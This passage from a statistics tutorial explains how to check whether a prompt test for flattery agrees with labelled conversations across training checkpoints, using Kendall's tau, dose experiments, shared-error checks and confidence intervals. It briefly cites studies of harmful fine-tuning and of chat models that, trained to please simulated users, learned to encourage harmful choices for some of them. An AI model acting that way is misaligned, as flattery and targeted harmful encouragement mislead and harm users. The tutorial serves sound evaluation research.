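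The R package *modifiedmk* implements several corrections to trend tests. It can replace the sample size with the equivalent number of independent values, resample blocks of consecutive values, or remove the part of each value that is predictable from the previous one (prewhitening).

These methods are of little use with six checkpoints, because the developer would have to estimate the autocorrelation from the same six scores, with a standard error of about 0.4. Correcting for persistence also doesn't remove a systematic trend. If flattery and reply length both rise because of how the model is trained, their agreement isn't due to chance drift in the scores.

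### The step count as a baseline

A simple check is to measure how well source B agrees with the step count, the number of training steps completed at each checkpoint. In the invented example, the step count gives the same ranking as the prompt test, so the developer could have ranked the checkpoints equally well without running the test.

The prompt test can do better than the step count only on pairs that the two order differently. If there are m such pairs, and source B agrees with the prompt test on k of them, then

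tau(A, B) − tau(step count, B) = 2(2k − m) / (n(n − 1)/2)

In the example, m is 0. If the prompt test had instead placed C3 below C2 and C6 below C5, as the labelled conversations do, m and k would both be 2 and the prompt test's tau would be 1, which is 0.27 above the baseline. Even this would be modest evidence, because if the two checkpoints in each pair really flattered equally often, source B would still agree with the prompt test on both pairs by chance about a quarter of the time.

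A test that has a lower tau than the step count may still be good, because the step count has no noise. Suppose flattery really rises by one standard error between neighbouring checkpoints. The step count then has an expected tau of 0.79 with source B, while a valid prompt test as noisy as source B has an expected tau of only 0.67. A lower tau than the step count's therefore means only that this run can't validate the test.

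### Partial Kendall's tau

Partial Kendall's tau is meant to measure the agreement that remains after allowing for a third ranking. With T for the step count, the formula is

partial tau = (tau_AB − tau_AT × tau_BT) / √((1 − tau_AT²)(1 − tau_BT²))

In the invented example, tau_AT is 1 and the other two values are both 0.73, so partial tau is 0/0, which is undefined. Source A ranks the checkpoints exactly in training order, so it has no departures from that order to compare with source B's.

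When partial tau is defined, it can depend on a single pair of checkpoints. If C2 had scored 17% on the prompt test instead of 15%, it would have ranked above C3, and partial tau would be 0.68. If C4 had scored 23% instead of 21%, it would have ranked above C5, and partial tau would be −0.10. Each change is only about one standard error.

Partial tau can also be above zero when the two sources are related only through time. In that case, if all three variables are normally distributed and each source has a Pearson correlation of 0.9 with time, the expected values of the three taus give a partial tau of 0.19.

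Controlling for step count can also remove real agreement. If training steadily makes a model more flattering, step count is a good measure of flattery, so controlling for it discards most of the agreement that comes from both sources ranking flattery correctly. Partial tau then measures only whether the sources agree about departures from the general order, and those departures may be small.

### Comparing changes between neighbours

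Another way to remove a steady trend is differencing, or comparing the changes from one checkpoint to the next. Ernst and colleagues note that the misleading correlations disappear when we correlate the steps of two random walks instead of their positions. For checkpoints, differencing tests whether flattery rises most in both sources at the same stages of training.

In the invented example, the five changes are 3, 1, 5, 1 and 8 points in source A and 3, −1, 4, 3 and −1 points in source B. Of the ten pairs of changes, four are concordant, three are discordant, one is tied in source A and two are tied in source B, so

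tau-b = (4 − 3) / √(8 × 9) = 0.12

This is weak evidence against agreement because the changes are so noisy. Each change combines the errors of two scores, and taking changes removes the trend, which made up most of the difference between checkpoints. In source B, the five changes have a variance of 5.8 squared percentage points. If flattery had risen by the same amount at every step, noise alone would have produced a variance of about 6.7. In source A, the observed variance is 8.8, and noise alone would produce about 9.1, or 4.5 if we allow for the shared prompts with the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier. Source B therefore gives no sign that flattery rose faster at some steps than at others, which leaves almost nothing to detect by comparing the changes.

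Source B would need about 2,200 labelled conversations per checkpoint, instead of 400, to reduce the standard error of a typical change from 2.4 points to 1. Even then, there would be only five changes, and a two-sided exact test would need a perfect match to reach significance. The test would also be approximate, because neighbouring changes share a checkpoint. If C3's score is too high by chance, the change before it is too large and the change after it is too small.

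Differencing removes a steady trend but not every shared pattern. Many scores rise quickly early in training and then level off, so two unrelated scores can both have large early changes and small late ones. Unequal spacing between checkpoints has a similar effect, since more can change over 10,000 steps than over 1,000. Dividing each change by the number of steps reduces the effect of spacing.

### Comparing runs at the same step

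Training time can't explain why two rankings agree if all the models ranked have trained for the same number of steps. The developer can train the model with several seeds, score all the runs at the same step with both sources, and rank the runs instead of the checkpoints. The runs differ only in their random seed, so they are exchangeable and the permutation test is valid.

The invented example has five runs at the stage of C5, with prompt-test scores of 22%, 19%, 25%, 21% and 28%. Suppose the developer labels 400 conversations from each, and the rates in source B are 17%, 13%, 18%, 15% and 16%. Eight of the ten pairs are concordant, so tau is 0.60. The two-sided p-value is 0.23, so the evidence is weak. But a shared trend over training can't have produced this agreement, because all five runs are at the same stage.

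To use all six stages, the developer can calculate tau between the runs at each stage and average the six values. The permutation test should then relabel whole runs, keeping each run's six scores together, because a run that is unusually flattering at C4 will often be unusually flattering at C5 too.

Models trained with different seeds may score too similarly to rank. The final HellaSwag scores of the ten models trained by Madaan and colleagues had a standard deviation of only 0.12 percentage points, or about 12 of the test's 10,042 questions. Yet within each run, ranking the checkpoints by HellaSwag score put them in almost perfect training order. Two such tests could therefore both track training progress well and still rank the seeds differently.

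Models trained with different recipes usually differ more. For example, the developer could vary the data used to teach the model to follow instructions and compare the resulting models at the same step. But the recipes may also change reply length or general quality, and both sources could be measuring those instead of flattery.

### Checkpoints ordered by a known dose

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by deciding in advance which models should show more of the behaviour. They make several copies of one checkpoint and train each for the same number of steps, varying the share of training examples that show the behaviour (the dose). If they assign the doses at random, the copies are exchangeable before training, and any consistent relation between dose and score is an effect of the training data.

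Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. They trained four open language models of seven to eight billion parameters on sets of 100 examples. The share of examples that showed a model complying with a harmful request ranged from 0% to 100%, and the rest were harmless. They trained each model ten times at each of 19 shares, for 100 steps per run, which gave 190 checkpoints per model.

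The score comes from the weights and doesn't require prompts. It measures whether training moved the weights more in the direction typical of models trained only on harmful compliance or in the direction typical of models trained on refusals and ordinary tasks. Spearman's rho between the score and the harmful share ranged from 0.986 to 0.992 in the four models.

Increasing the share of harmful compliance in the training data also adds harmful requests, so the score might have reflected the requests instead of the replies. Bao and colleagues therefore trained pairs of models on the same requests and harmless examples, with the same example order and seed. One model in each pair learned to comply and the other to refuse. As the share of harmful requests grew, the score rose in the models that complied but stayed much lower and generally fell in the models that refused. A developer studying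 flattery could copy this control by training one model on flattering replies and another on honest replies to the same prompts.

They also tested whether the score just measured the amount of training, by scoring 300 checkpoints after 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps. The weights moved further from their starting point as training continued, with every kind of data. But for refusals and ordinary tasks, the score stayed flat or fell in six of the eight combinations of model and data. It rose modestly in the other two, so training time may have had a small effect of its own.

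The same 300 checkpoints show how much agreement can come from differences in training. The researchers compared the score with the rate at which four automated attacks got each checkpoint to produce harmful replies. They then recalculated the correlation, controlling for the type of training data and the stage of training.

| Model | rho over all checkpoints | Partial correlation, controlling for data type and stage |
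|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Mistral | 0.72 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| OLMo | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Much of the original agreement therefore came from differences between types of data and stages of training. Separating a model trained to comply from one trained to refuse is useful, but it's easier than ranking similar checkpoints. In three of the four models, some agreement remained after the controls.

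Dose experiments can also make a test look better than it would in practice. Shares from 0% to 100% produce much larger differences than neighbouring checkpoints usually have. When Bao and colleagues compared models trained on 5% harmful compliance with models trained on none, the models trained on 5% scored higher in 99.5% of pairs, averaged over the four models. With 1% harmful compliance, the figure was only 72%. A developer should therefore include doses small enough to produce differences like those between the real checkpoints. A test that passes the dose experiment could still miss flattery that arises during ordinary training, which may look different from flattery that the developer deliberately trained into a model.

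### Errors that both sources share

Two sources can also agree because they make the same mistakes. For random errors, the effect on the ordinary correlation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R_A × R_B) + error correlation × √((1 − R_A)(1 − R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the reliabilities of the two sources. With the reliabilities from the invented example, 0.91 and 0.78, an error correlation of 0.3 would add only 0.04. If both reliabilities were 0.5, it would add 0.15.

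Systematic errors can do more damage because they recur in repeated measurements, which makes the scores look more reliable than they are. Suppose both sources use the same grading model, and its false-alarm rate rises from 2% at C1 to 12% at C6 as the replies get longer. If every checkpoint flattered in 10% of replies and the grader caught 90% of these, the measured rate would rise from 11% to 20% in both sources, so they would agree closely on an increase even though the true rate had not changed.

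To test for this, the developer can have two graders each judge the replies from both sources, then calculate tau for all four combinations. If tau is 0.87 when either grader judges both sources but 0.47 when each source has a different grader, shared grading errors probably explain much of the agreement. If instead one grader is noisier, tau would be lowest when that grader judges both sources. Two language models may still share a weakness, such as mistaking warmth for flattery, so at least one grader should be a person who doesn't know which checkpoint wrote each reply.

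If both sources use the same prompts, the developer can split the prompts randomly into two halves and compute tau between the sources twice, once with both on the same half and once with each on a different half. If tau is clearly higher on the same half over many random splits, part of the agreement comes from the particular prompts.

Two sources can also share errors specific to one training run. In Li and Ni's simulation, raising the correlation between these errors to 0.6 inflated the estimated correlation by 0.29. They propose using a different seed for each score, which removes the shared errors but not the shared trend, because both runs will usually change in similar ways as training goes on.

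Comparing the prompt test with unrelated behaviours can reveal both shared trends and shared errors. Suppose the people who label source B also record 19 other behaviours, such as how often a reply contains a list or an apology. The developer then calculates tau between the prompt test's flattery score and each of the 19. If tau is 0.73 or more for seven of them, the prompt test agrees with labelled flattery no better than with those seven behaviours, which it was never meant to measure.

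## Putting an interval on the agreement

The developer in the invented example has a tau of 0.73. A 95% interval would show how far the true agreement could plausibly be from that value, but its width depends on which parts of the experiment the developer imagines repeating. Tau could change if the developer tested the same six checkpoints on new prompts, chose different checkpoints, or trained the model again.

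### What the interval is about

| Claim | What stays the same | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| The sources agree about these six checkpoints | The saved weights | Prompts, conversations and answers |
| They agree about other checkpoints like these | The way the developer trains and picks checkpoints | The checkpoints, and everything in the row above |
| They agree in other runs of this recipe | The recipe and the six stages | The seed, and everything in the first row |

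The first claim can refer to two different values. One is the tau the developer would get by measuring the same six checkpoints again with new prompts and conversations. The other is the tau between the checkpoints' true orders, which we could see only if the scores had no noise. When the true orders agree, the tau from repeated measurement will usually be lower because of the agreement ceiling.

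The second claim is hard to make precise for a single run. Most formulas treat the items as independent random draws from a large population, which checkpoints from one run are not.

### Fisher-type intervals

The simplest interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For a tau of 0.73 with six checkpoints, the standard error is about 0.22, so this interval would run from 0.31 to 1.16, although tau can't exceed 1. The statistician Ronald Fisher solved this problem for the ordinary correlation by calculating the interval on a scale that stretches the values near 1 and −1, then converting the limits back:

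z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

limits on the stretched scale = z ± 1.96 × c/√(n − b)

limit for r = (e^(2 × limit) − 1)/(e^(2 × limit) + 1)

Here r is the observed coefficient and n is the number of items. *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations* (Bonett and Wright, 2000) gives the constants c and b for each coefficient.

| Coefficient | c | b | Accurate for values |
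|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correlation | 1 | 3 | – |
| Kendall's tau | √0.437 = 0.66 | 4 | between −0.8 and 0.8 |
| Spearman's rho | √(1 + rho²/2) | 3 | between −0.95 and 0.95 |

In the invented example, tau has a z of 0.94, and the interval extends 0.92 on either side. Converted back to tau, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.95. The interval for rho runs from 0.07 to 0.99. The tau formula divides by zero when there are four checkpoints, and a perfect match makes z infinite however many there are.

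These intervals shrink slowly as checkpoints are added. With a tau of about 0.73, the interval would run from 0.28 to 0.92 for eight checkpoints and from 0.55 to 0.85 for 20. Bonett and Wright calculate that an interval 0.2 wide around a tau of 0.70 requires 49 items.

The formulas assume that the checkpoints are independent draws from a larger population, so they address the claim about other checkpoints. They also assume that the two scores would be jointly normal after some increasing transformation of each. They don't use the standard errors of the scores, so a tau of 0.73 gets the same interval whether each score comes from 40 prompts or 4,000.

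### How the formulas perform in small samples

Statisticians check such formulas by simulating many samples from a population with a known correlation and measuring how often the interval contains that correlation (the coverage). Long and Cliff (1997), in *Confidence intervals for Kendall's tau*, did this with samples of 10, 50 and 200 and true taus from 0 to 0.71. The interval with the best coverage used a variance for tau estimated from the sample. According to Bonett and Wright, the same study found that the Fisher-type interval for tau works reasonably well with more than 10 items. Bonett and Wright's own simulations for rho started at 20 items, where coverage was between 94.0% and 95.8%.

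Ties make the interval less reliable. Ornstein and Lyhagen (2016), in *Asymptotic Properties of Spearman's Rank Correlation for Variables with Finite Support*, simulated 25 observations of two variables with only five categories each. A test based on a large-sample formula that allows for ties wrongly rejected the true rho in 9.3% of samples instead of 5%. When the variance was estimated by resampling the data, the test wrongly rejected it in 6.0%.

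None of these simulations covers four to eight items, but we can calculate coverage exactly when the two sources are unrelated. With six checkpoints, the Fisher-type interval for tau then excludes zero, the true value, if at most two pairs are discordant or at most two are concordant. This happens in 40 of the 720 orderings, so coverage is 94.4%. For five to eight checkpoints, it ranges from 94% to 98%. The formula is less reliable when agreement is high, because perfect matches are then common.

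### An exact interval from counting orderings

The counts of orderings from the permutation test can also give an interval that handles perfect matches. It needs a model of how agreement varies. In the Mallows model, a standard model for rankings, each extra discordant pair multiplies the probability of an ordering by the same factor, q. When q is 1, all orderings are equally likely, and as q approaches 0, the two rankings nearly always match. The calculation has three steps:

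1. Find the q at which the observed number of discordant pairs or fewer would occur with a probability of 2.5%.
2. Find the q at which the observed number or more would occur with a probability of 2.5%.
3. Calculate the average tau for each q. These are the lower and upper limits.

For the invented example, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.97. It includes zero, as expected from the two-sided p-value of 0.056, whereas the Fisher-type interval just excludes zero. If there are no discordant pairs, step 2 has no solution and the upper limit is 1. When the two rankings match perfectly, the interval is 0.42 to 1 for six checkpoints and −0.12 to 1 for four.

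The Mallows model can also be used to check the Fisher-type formula, which does badly when agreement is high. If the average tau over six checkpoints is 0.80, the two rankings match perfectly in about a quarter of cases. The formula gives no usable interval in those cases, so its coverage is at most about 75%. One weakness of the model is that it treats a swap of two nearly equal checkpoints as no more likely than a swap of two adjacent checkpoints that differ greatly.

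### Resampling prompts, checkpoints or both

The bootstrap replaces formulas with repeated draws from the developer's own data. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, adapted it to comparisons of two sources. They studied automatic scores for machine-written summaries and how well these scores ranked summarisation systems compared with human ratings. With checkpoints in place of systems and prompts in place of the documents to be summarised, the full version works like this:

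1. Draw six checkpoints at random from the six, with replacement, so that some can appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw 400 prompts from the 400, also with replacement.
3. Calculate each drawn checkpoint's flattery rate on the drawn prompts.
4. Do the same for the labelled conversations and calculate tau between the two sets of rates.
5. Repeat all this thousands of times and report the middle 95% of the values.

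Skipping step 1 keeps the checkpoints fixed, so the interval applies only to these six. If step 1 is kept but the prompts and conversations are not redrawn, the interval applies to other checkpoints scored on the same material.

When all six checkpoints have answered the same prompts, the developer must resample the prompts and keep all six answers to each one together, to preserve the correlation between the checkpoints' errors. *Probabilistic performance estimators for computational chemistry methods* (2020) finds that such correlations usually make rankings more robust, and that paired resampling accounts for them without estimating them. The labelled conversations differ between checkpoints, so the developer draws a separate sample of them for each checkpoint.

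To compare the versions, Deutsch, Dror and Roth randomly split the systems and documents of three data sets into halves. They calculated a 95% interval from one half and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. The table shows how often it did over 1,000 splits. The correlation here is the ordinary one between the systems' average scores.

| Data set | Systems in each half | Fisher formula | Resample systems | Resample documents | Resample both |
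|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAC 2008 | 29 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| News summaries, first set of ratings | 8 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| News summaries, second set of ratings | about 12 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The researchers recommend resampling both systems and documents, because the coverage of the resulting intervals is closest to 95%. Covering the other half's correlation 95% of the time is the right standard for predicting the correlation in a new set of systems and documents, but it is too strict for estimating the underlying correlation. The other half's correlation has its own sampling error, so the difference between the halves has a standard error √2 times as large as either estimate's. An interval with 95% coverage of the underlying correlation would therefore contain the other half's value only about 83% of the time.

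By that standard, resampling both gave intervals that were about right for TAC 2008 and too wide for the two smaller sets, where the Fisher formula came closer. Resampling documents alone made the intervals too narrow on all three sets. A developer who resamples only prompts therefore shouldn't present the interval as evidence about other checkpoints.

The intervals were wide even though there were more systems than a developer usually has checkpoints. On a set of 16 systems, the interval for the tau between human ratings and ROUGE-2, a common automatic score that counts shared word pairs, ran from −0.09 to 0.84.

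### Why resampling six checkpoints fails

Six checkpoints are too few for step 1. The draw can produce only 462 distinct sets of six, and only 1.5% of draws include every checkpoint. An average draw contains four different checkpoints and two copies.

Copies of a checkpoint have the same score in both sources, so they are tied. With tau-a, these ties lower the average over all draws from 0.73 to 0.61. Tau-b leaves them out, and its middle 95% in the invented example runs from 0.11 to 1, but neither limit is very informative. Tau-b is exactly 1 in 29% of draws, only because those draws leave out at least one checkpoint from each discordant pair. The lowest values come from draws made up mostly of copies of a discordant pair. For example, if a draw contains C2 three times, C3 twice and C1 once, six pairs are discordant and five are concordant, so tau-b is −0.09.

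If the two rankings match perfectly, they also match perfectly in every draw, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. That interval shows no uncertainty, even though a perfect match can also arise by chance.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap adjusts the interval's limits for bias and skewness, but it can't add variation that is missing from the draws. *CT–Clinical Dissociation and Focal Obstruction in Feline Chronic Rhinosinusitis*, a study of ten cats, used it for a rho but warned that its coverage is reduced in very small samples.

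### Why adding noise to noisy scores lowers tau

Resampling only the prompts and conversations doesn't duplicate any checkpoints. With 400 of each, it is nearly the same as adding a random error to each score, with a standard deviation equal to that score's standard error. Curran (2014), in *Monte Carlo error analyses of Spearman's rank test*, calls adding such errors the perturbation method and recommends it to astronomers, who usually report rho without its uncertainty.

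If the checkpoints' errors are independent, the middle 95% of the resulting taus in the invented example runs from about 0.33 to 1. The average is 0.68, lower than the observed 0.73. The measured scores already contain one set of errors, and the method adds a second, which usually lowers tau further.

Noise can lower tau substantially, and resampling can lower it further. Suppose six evenly spaced checkpoints have the same true order in both rankings, and neighbours differ by one standard error. The true tau is then 1, but the measured tau averages 0.67 and the resampled tau averages 0.51. Correcting the measured value by adding back the 0.16 difference between measured and resampled tau would give 0.83, which recovers only about half of the 0.33 lost to noise.

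*TNOs are Cool* (2012), a survey of small bodies beyond Neptune, also notes that simulating the error bars degrades the correlation. Its authors wanted an interval that covered both the measurement errors and the choice of objects. Running 1,000 bootstraps on each of 1,000 simulations would have taken too much computing, so they combined the two standard deviations on Fisher's stretched scale:

combined standard deviation = √(standard deviation from errors² + standard deviation from resampling objects²)

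This saves time but can count the measurement errors twice. Resampling objects already reflects much of the noise, because each resampled object keeps its measured value, including the error.

### A range for the true orders

The resolved pairs give a range for the tau between the true orders without adding noise. In the invented example, 52 orders fit source A's results under Tukey's threshold, and 150 fit source B's. We can calculate tau between each of the 52 and each of the 150, and report the lowest and highest values, which are −0.47 and 1.

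Each list contains its source's true order with a probability of about 95%. If the sources' errors are independent, the probability that both lists do is about 90%, which is the interval's confidence level. The interval doesn't depend on how the true rates are distributed, but it is wide enough to include both perfect agreement and disagreement about most pairs. More prompts would narrow it by settling the order of more pairs of checkpoints, while adding noise to the scores could only describe the data the developer already has.

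### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian interval for tau needs a prior and a formula for the probability of the data given tau. Tau doesn't come with such a formula because it uses only ranks. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) supplies one by assuming that the ranks come from two unobserved, normally distributed variables. It estimates the correlation r between these variables and converts it to tau with the arcsine formula used earlier for the ceiling. The paper presents this as an improvement on an earlier Bayesian method that relied on large-sample properties of tau.

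With six checkpoints, the prior has a large influence. The table uses Bonett and Wright's standard error and a normal prior centred on zero on the stretched scale. This approximation is rough, but it shows how much the choice of prior matters.

| Prior belief: tau is 95% likely to lie between | Middle estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| −0.96 and 0.96 | 0.65 | −0.06 to 0.92 |
| −0.75 and 0.75 | 0.46 | −0.17 to 0.82 |

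Neither version uses the noise in the scores. A fuller model includes the true flattery rates as unknowns:

1. The true rates of each checkpoint in the two sources come from a joint normal distribution with unknown averages, spreads and correlation r.
2. Each measured rate equals the true rate plus an error with the known standard error.
3. Software draws many sets of true rates and correlations that are plausible given the data and the priors.
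4. In each set, the developer calculates tau between the six pairs of true rates.

The middle 95% of the taus from step 4 is an interval for the true agreement on these six checkpoints. Converting each drawn r to tau with the arcsine formula instead gives an interval for the agreement on other checkpoints like them. The model doesn't count the noise twice, which would lower tau.

It does so only if it allows the true rates in the two sources to be correlated. A simpler model with a separate flat prior for every rate gives an average tau of 0.68 and an interval from about 0.33 to 1, the same result as adding noise to the scores. Flat priors are not neutral here, because they treat the true orders in the two sources as unrelated before the data come in.

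### Resampling whole runs

To calculate an interval that applies to other runs, the developer needs several runs. The developer calculates tau within each run and treats each result as one observation. Suppose five runs in the invented example have taus of 0.73, 0.47, 0.87, 0.60 and 0.73. Their average is 0.68 and their standard deviation is 0.15. With five values, Student's t distribution gives a 95% interval that extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the average, from 0.49 to 0.87.

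Each run's scores have their own noise, so the differences between runs already reflect most of it. But if all runs use the same prompts, an unlucky choice of prompts affects all five taus together, and the interval doesn't include that uncertainty.

The developer could also resample whole runs, keeping each run's six checkpoints together. With only five runs, this gives an interval of about 0.56 to 0.80, which is too narrow. This method becomes useful with perhaps 20 or more runs.

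Repeating the runs also doesn't remove a trend they all share. *A Weak Temporal Association Between Multi-Week Geomagnetic Activity and Satellite-Derived Solar-Induced Chlorophyll* makes this point about a similar method. It compares one worldwide record of magnetic activity with plant measurements from many map cells, and resamples whole cells with all their daily observations. The resulting interval shows how much rho varies with the cells sampled, but doesn't test whether the two records match in time better than chance. Similarly, five runs that share a trend can give a narrow interval around a misleading tau.

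### Leaving out one checkpoint at a time

Leaving out each checkpoint in turn shows whether the result depends on any one of them. In the invented example, tau is 0.60 when C1 or C4 is left out and 0.80 when any other checkpoint is. The average of these six values is 0.73, the same as the original tau. The two always match when there are no ties, because each pair of checkpoints is left out equally often.

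The range from 0.60 to 0.80 is much too narrow to serve as a confidence interval. Any two of the smaller sets share at least four of their five checkpoints, so their taus can't differ much. The jackknife corrects for this overlap:

standard error = √((n − 1)/n × sum of (tau without checkpoint i − average)²)

For the example, this gives 0.21, close to the 0.22 from Bonett and Wright's formula. If the rankings match perfectly, the jackknife fails in the same way as the bootstrap, giving a standard error of zero.

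In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) combine leaving out models with resampling seeds. They trained 11 chat models, with three seeds each, to please simulated users, half of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices or for their political views. They measured how much each model learned to give that half what they wanted while treating the other users better. When the models acted as therapists, larger models did this less, with a rho of −0.84 between size and the harmful behaviour.

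For the seeds, they picked one of the three at random for each model, recalculated rho and repeated this many times. The middle 95% of the resulting values ran from −0.84 to −0.57, so the original value lies at the very edge of its own interval. The likely reason is again extra noise, which pulls rho towards zero, because each resample uses only one seed while the paper reports averages over three. The interval therefore describes experiments with one seed per model. Drawing three seeds with replacement for each model and averaging them would have matched the original design better.

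Resampling seeds doesn't show how the result would change with different models, so the researchers also recomputed rho leaving out each model in turn. In the therapist setting, rho stayed between −0.94 and −0.82, so no single model was responsible for the result.

The same check reveals a problem in their political setting, where the rho between size and harmful behaviour was 0.72 but the reported leave-one-out range is 0.12 to 0.56. With 11 untied models, the average of the leave-one-out values can't differ from the original rho by more than 0.05, so at least one value should have been 0.67 or higher. The range must contain an error or come from different data, so it can't be used to judge how robust that correlation is.

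### An interval that holds one ranking fixed

*RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) tested whether a simulation ranks language models in the same order as real evidence does. Twelve models forecast the effects of changes in simulated bank call centres, such as adding evening staff, and of 33 changes that real organisations had made, with names and dates disguised. Rho between the two rankings was 0.92.

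To get an interval, the researchers resampled the 33 real changes 2,000 times, each time recalculating the models' scores and comparing the new ranking with the original ranking from the simulation. The interval ran from 0.50 to 0.92. Its upper limit equals the observed value, which they attribute to rho already being near its maximum. The second set of errors probably contributed too, since several models in the middle of the ranking had such close scores that a small change could reorder them.

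They state clearly that the interval holds the simulation's ranking fixed and leaves out its uncertainty. They could have included it, because they had already calculated intervals for the simulation's scores by resampling the simulated banks and then the runs within each bank, with the same draws for every model. Drawing new banks and new real changes in each round would have covered both sources of uncertainty, but it would also have lowered rho further.

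The interval also holds the 12 models fixed. The Fisher-type formula, which treats the models as random draws, gives 0.67 to 0.98. The two intervals measure different sources of uncertainty, so neither can be used to check the other. The narrower interval doesn't show that the real changes matter less than the choice of models, because it doesn't account for the role of chance in which changes the researchers found.

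Leaving out any one model kept rho at 0.90 or higher, but leaving out the two changes at a US bank lowered it to 0.73. A permutation test of the rank correlation gave a p-value of 0.0002, while a test of whether the models' scores on the real changes differed at all gave 0.07. The two rankings are therefore very likely related, but the real changes don't separate the individual models well.

A developer can use the same approach when one source is much noisier than the other. In the invented example, resampling only the labelled conversations would show how much the smaller gaps in source B matter. The report should then name the source that stayed fixed.

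### Matching the method to the claim

| Claim | Suitable method | Result in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| A repeat with new prompts would give similar agreement about these six checkpoints | Resample prompts and conversations, and report the average to show the downward pull | about 0.33 to 1, average 0.68 |
| The true orders of these six checkpoints agree | Orders that fit the resolved pairs, or a Bayesian model with correlated true rates | −0.47 to 1 (90% interval, from the resolved pairs) |
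| Other checkpoints like these would agree | Exact interval from the Mallows model with up to about ten checkpoints, Fisher-type interval with more | −0.02 to 0.97 |
| Other runs of the recipe would agree | Average tau over separate runs, with a t interval | 0.49 to 0.87 with five runs |
| No single checkpoint decides the result | Leave out each checkpoint in turn | 0.60 to 0.80 (a range, not a confidence interval) |

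With one run, the developer can't use the fourth row, and the third requires treating checkpoints from one run as independent draws. The first two rows fit the data best because they concern only the six saved checkpoints. The developer should decide which claim to make before calculating the intervals, because choosing the narrowest of the five afterward would make the result look more certain than it is.

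## Reporting whether the two sources agree

The developer in the invented example now has a tau, a p-value, several intervals and a ceiling, but readers of the paper mainly want to know whether the two sources agree. The verdict can be that they agree, that they disagree, or that the data are inconclusive. The developer should write down the rule for each verdict before scoring any checkpoint, because the same scores can lead to different verdicts under different rules.

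### Three verdicts and a smallest useful agreement

The rule starts from the smallest agreement that would be useful, which depends on the decision. Suppose the developer wants to use the prompt test to tell which of two checkpoints flatters less, and would accept a wrong order in at most three of the 15 pairs. The smallest useful tau is then (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60. The developer calculates an interval for the tau between the true orders and compares it with this value:

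- The sources agree if the whole interval is at or above 0.60.
- They disagree if the whole interval is below 0.60.
- The data can't tell if the interval extends to both sides of 0.60.

In the invented example, the interval for the true orders runs from −0.47 to 1, so the data can't tell.

Noise could push the whole interval for the measured tau below 0.60 even if both sources had the same true order, so that interval wouldn't be enough to judge whether they agree.

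Some verdicts may be impossible however the two rankings compare. If the claim concerns other checkpoints like these, the developer would use the exact interval from the Mallows model. With six checkpoints, the interval's lower limit is only 0.42 even for a perfect match, which rules out a verdict of agreement. A verdict of disagreement requires at least eight discordant pairs. With eight checkpoints, a perfect match gives a lower limit of 0.68, but a single discordant pair lowers it to about 0.5.

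A result that isn't significant doesn't show disagreement. The p-value in the example is 0.056, but the interval includes perfect agreement. To claim disagreement, the developer must show that the agreement is too low to be useful, and the permutation test doesn't test that. A significant result isn't enough to claim agreement either, since the true tau could still be below 0.60.

### Crossing the resolved pairs

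The developer can also give a verdict on each pair of checkpoints. Li and Ni do this for language models tested in two prompt settings. They certify a winner if the simultaneous intervals for both settings exclude zero on the same side. If the intervals exclude zero on opposite sides, they call the pair protocol-dependent. Otherwise, they refuse to name a winner. This gave 221 certified pairs, 33 refusals, and 16 protocol-dependent pairs, which are the reversals already mentioned. They stress that a refusal is not evidence of a tie, and they report the intervals for refused pairs too.

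The rule is more cautious than averaging the settings. In simulations where both settings had the same order, it gave the right verdict for 89.5% of pairs, while averaging resolved nearly all of them. Where the settings had opposite orders, the rule detected 68.3% of the reversals and gave no verdict on the rest. Averaging wrongly produced a single overall winner for 64.6% of all the reversed pairs.

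The same rule works for checkpoints if the two evidence sources replace the two prompt settings. The table gives the z-values from the unpaired standard errors. A pair of checkpoints counts as "agree" if both sources resolve it in the same direction.

| Pair (invented data) | z in A | z in B | Verdict at 1.96 | Verdict with Bonferroni, 2.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, C5 | 3.8 | 3.9 | agree | agree |
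| C1, C6 | 6.4 | 3.5 | agree | agree |
| C1, C4 | 3.5 | 2.7 | agree | undecided |
| C2, C5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | agree | undecided |
| C2, C6 | 5.2 | 2.1 | agree | undecided |
| C3, C5 | 2.2 | 2.9 | agree | undecided |
| C3, C6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | agree | undecided |
| C2, C4 | 2.2 | 1.3 | undecided (only A resolves it) | undecided |
| C4, C6 | 2.9 | 0.8 | undecided (only A resolves it) | undecided |
| C5, C6 | 2.6 | −0.4 | undecided (only A resolves it) | undecided |
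| C1, C2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | undecided | undecided |
| C1, C3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | undecided | undecided |
| C2, C3 | 0.4 | −0.5 | undecided | undecided |
| C3, C4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | undecided | undecided |
| C4, C5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | undecided | undecided |

At a threshold of 1.96, both sources resolve seven of the 15 pairs and agree on the direction of each, while the other eight pairs are undecided. Each of the seven pairs has one checkpoint from the first half of the run and one from the second, so they show agreement on how early checkpoints rank against late ones but provide no evidence of agreement on the order within either half.

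With a Bonferroni correction over 15 pairs, only two pairs remain, C1 with C5 and C1 with C6. The correction doesn't need to be doubled for the two sources. Wrongly claiming that the sources share an order for a pair requires a false result in at least one source, and the threshold already limits how often that happens.

The choice of rule also changes the p-value. It is 0.056 when all pairs are compared by raw order. When only pairs that both sources resolve count, it is 0.28 under Tukey's threshold. Under the 1.96 rule it is 0.022, because 16 of the 720 relabelings give seven matches or seven mismatches.

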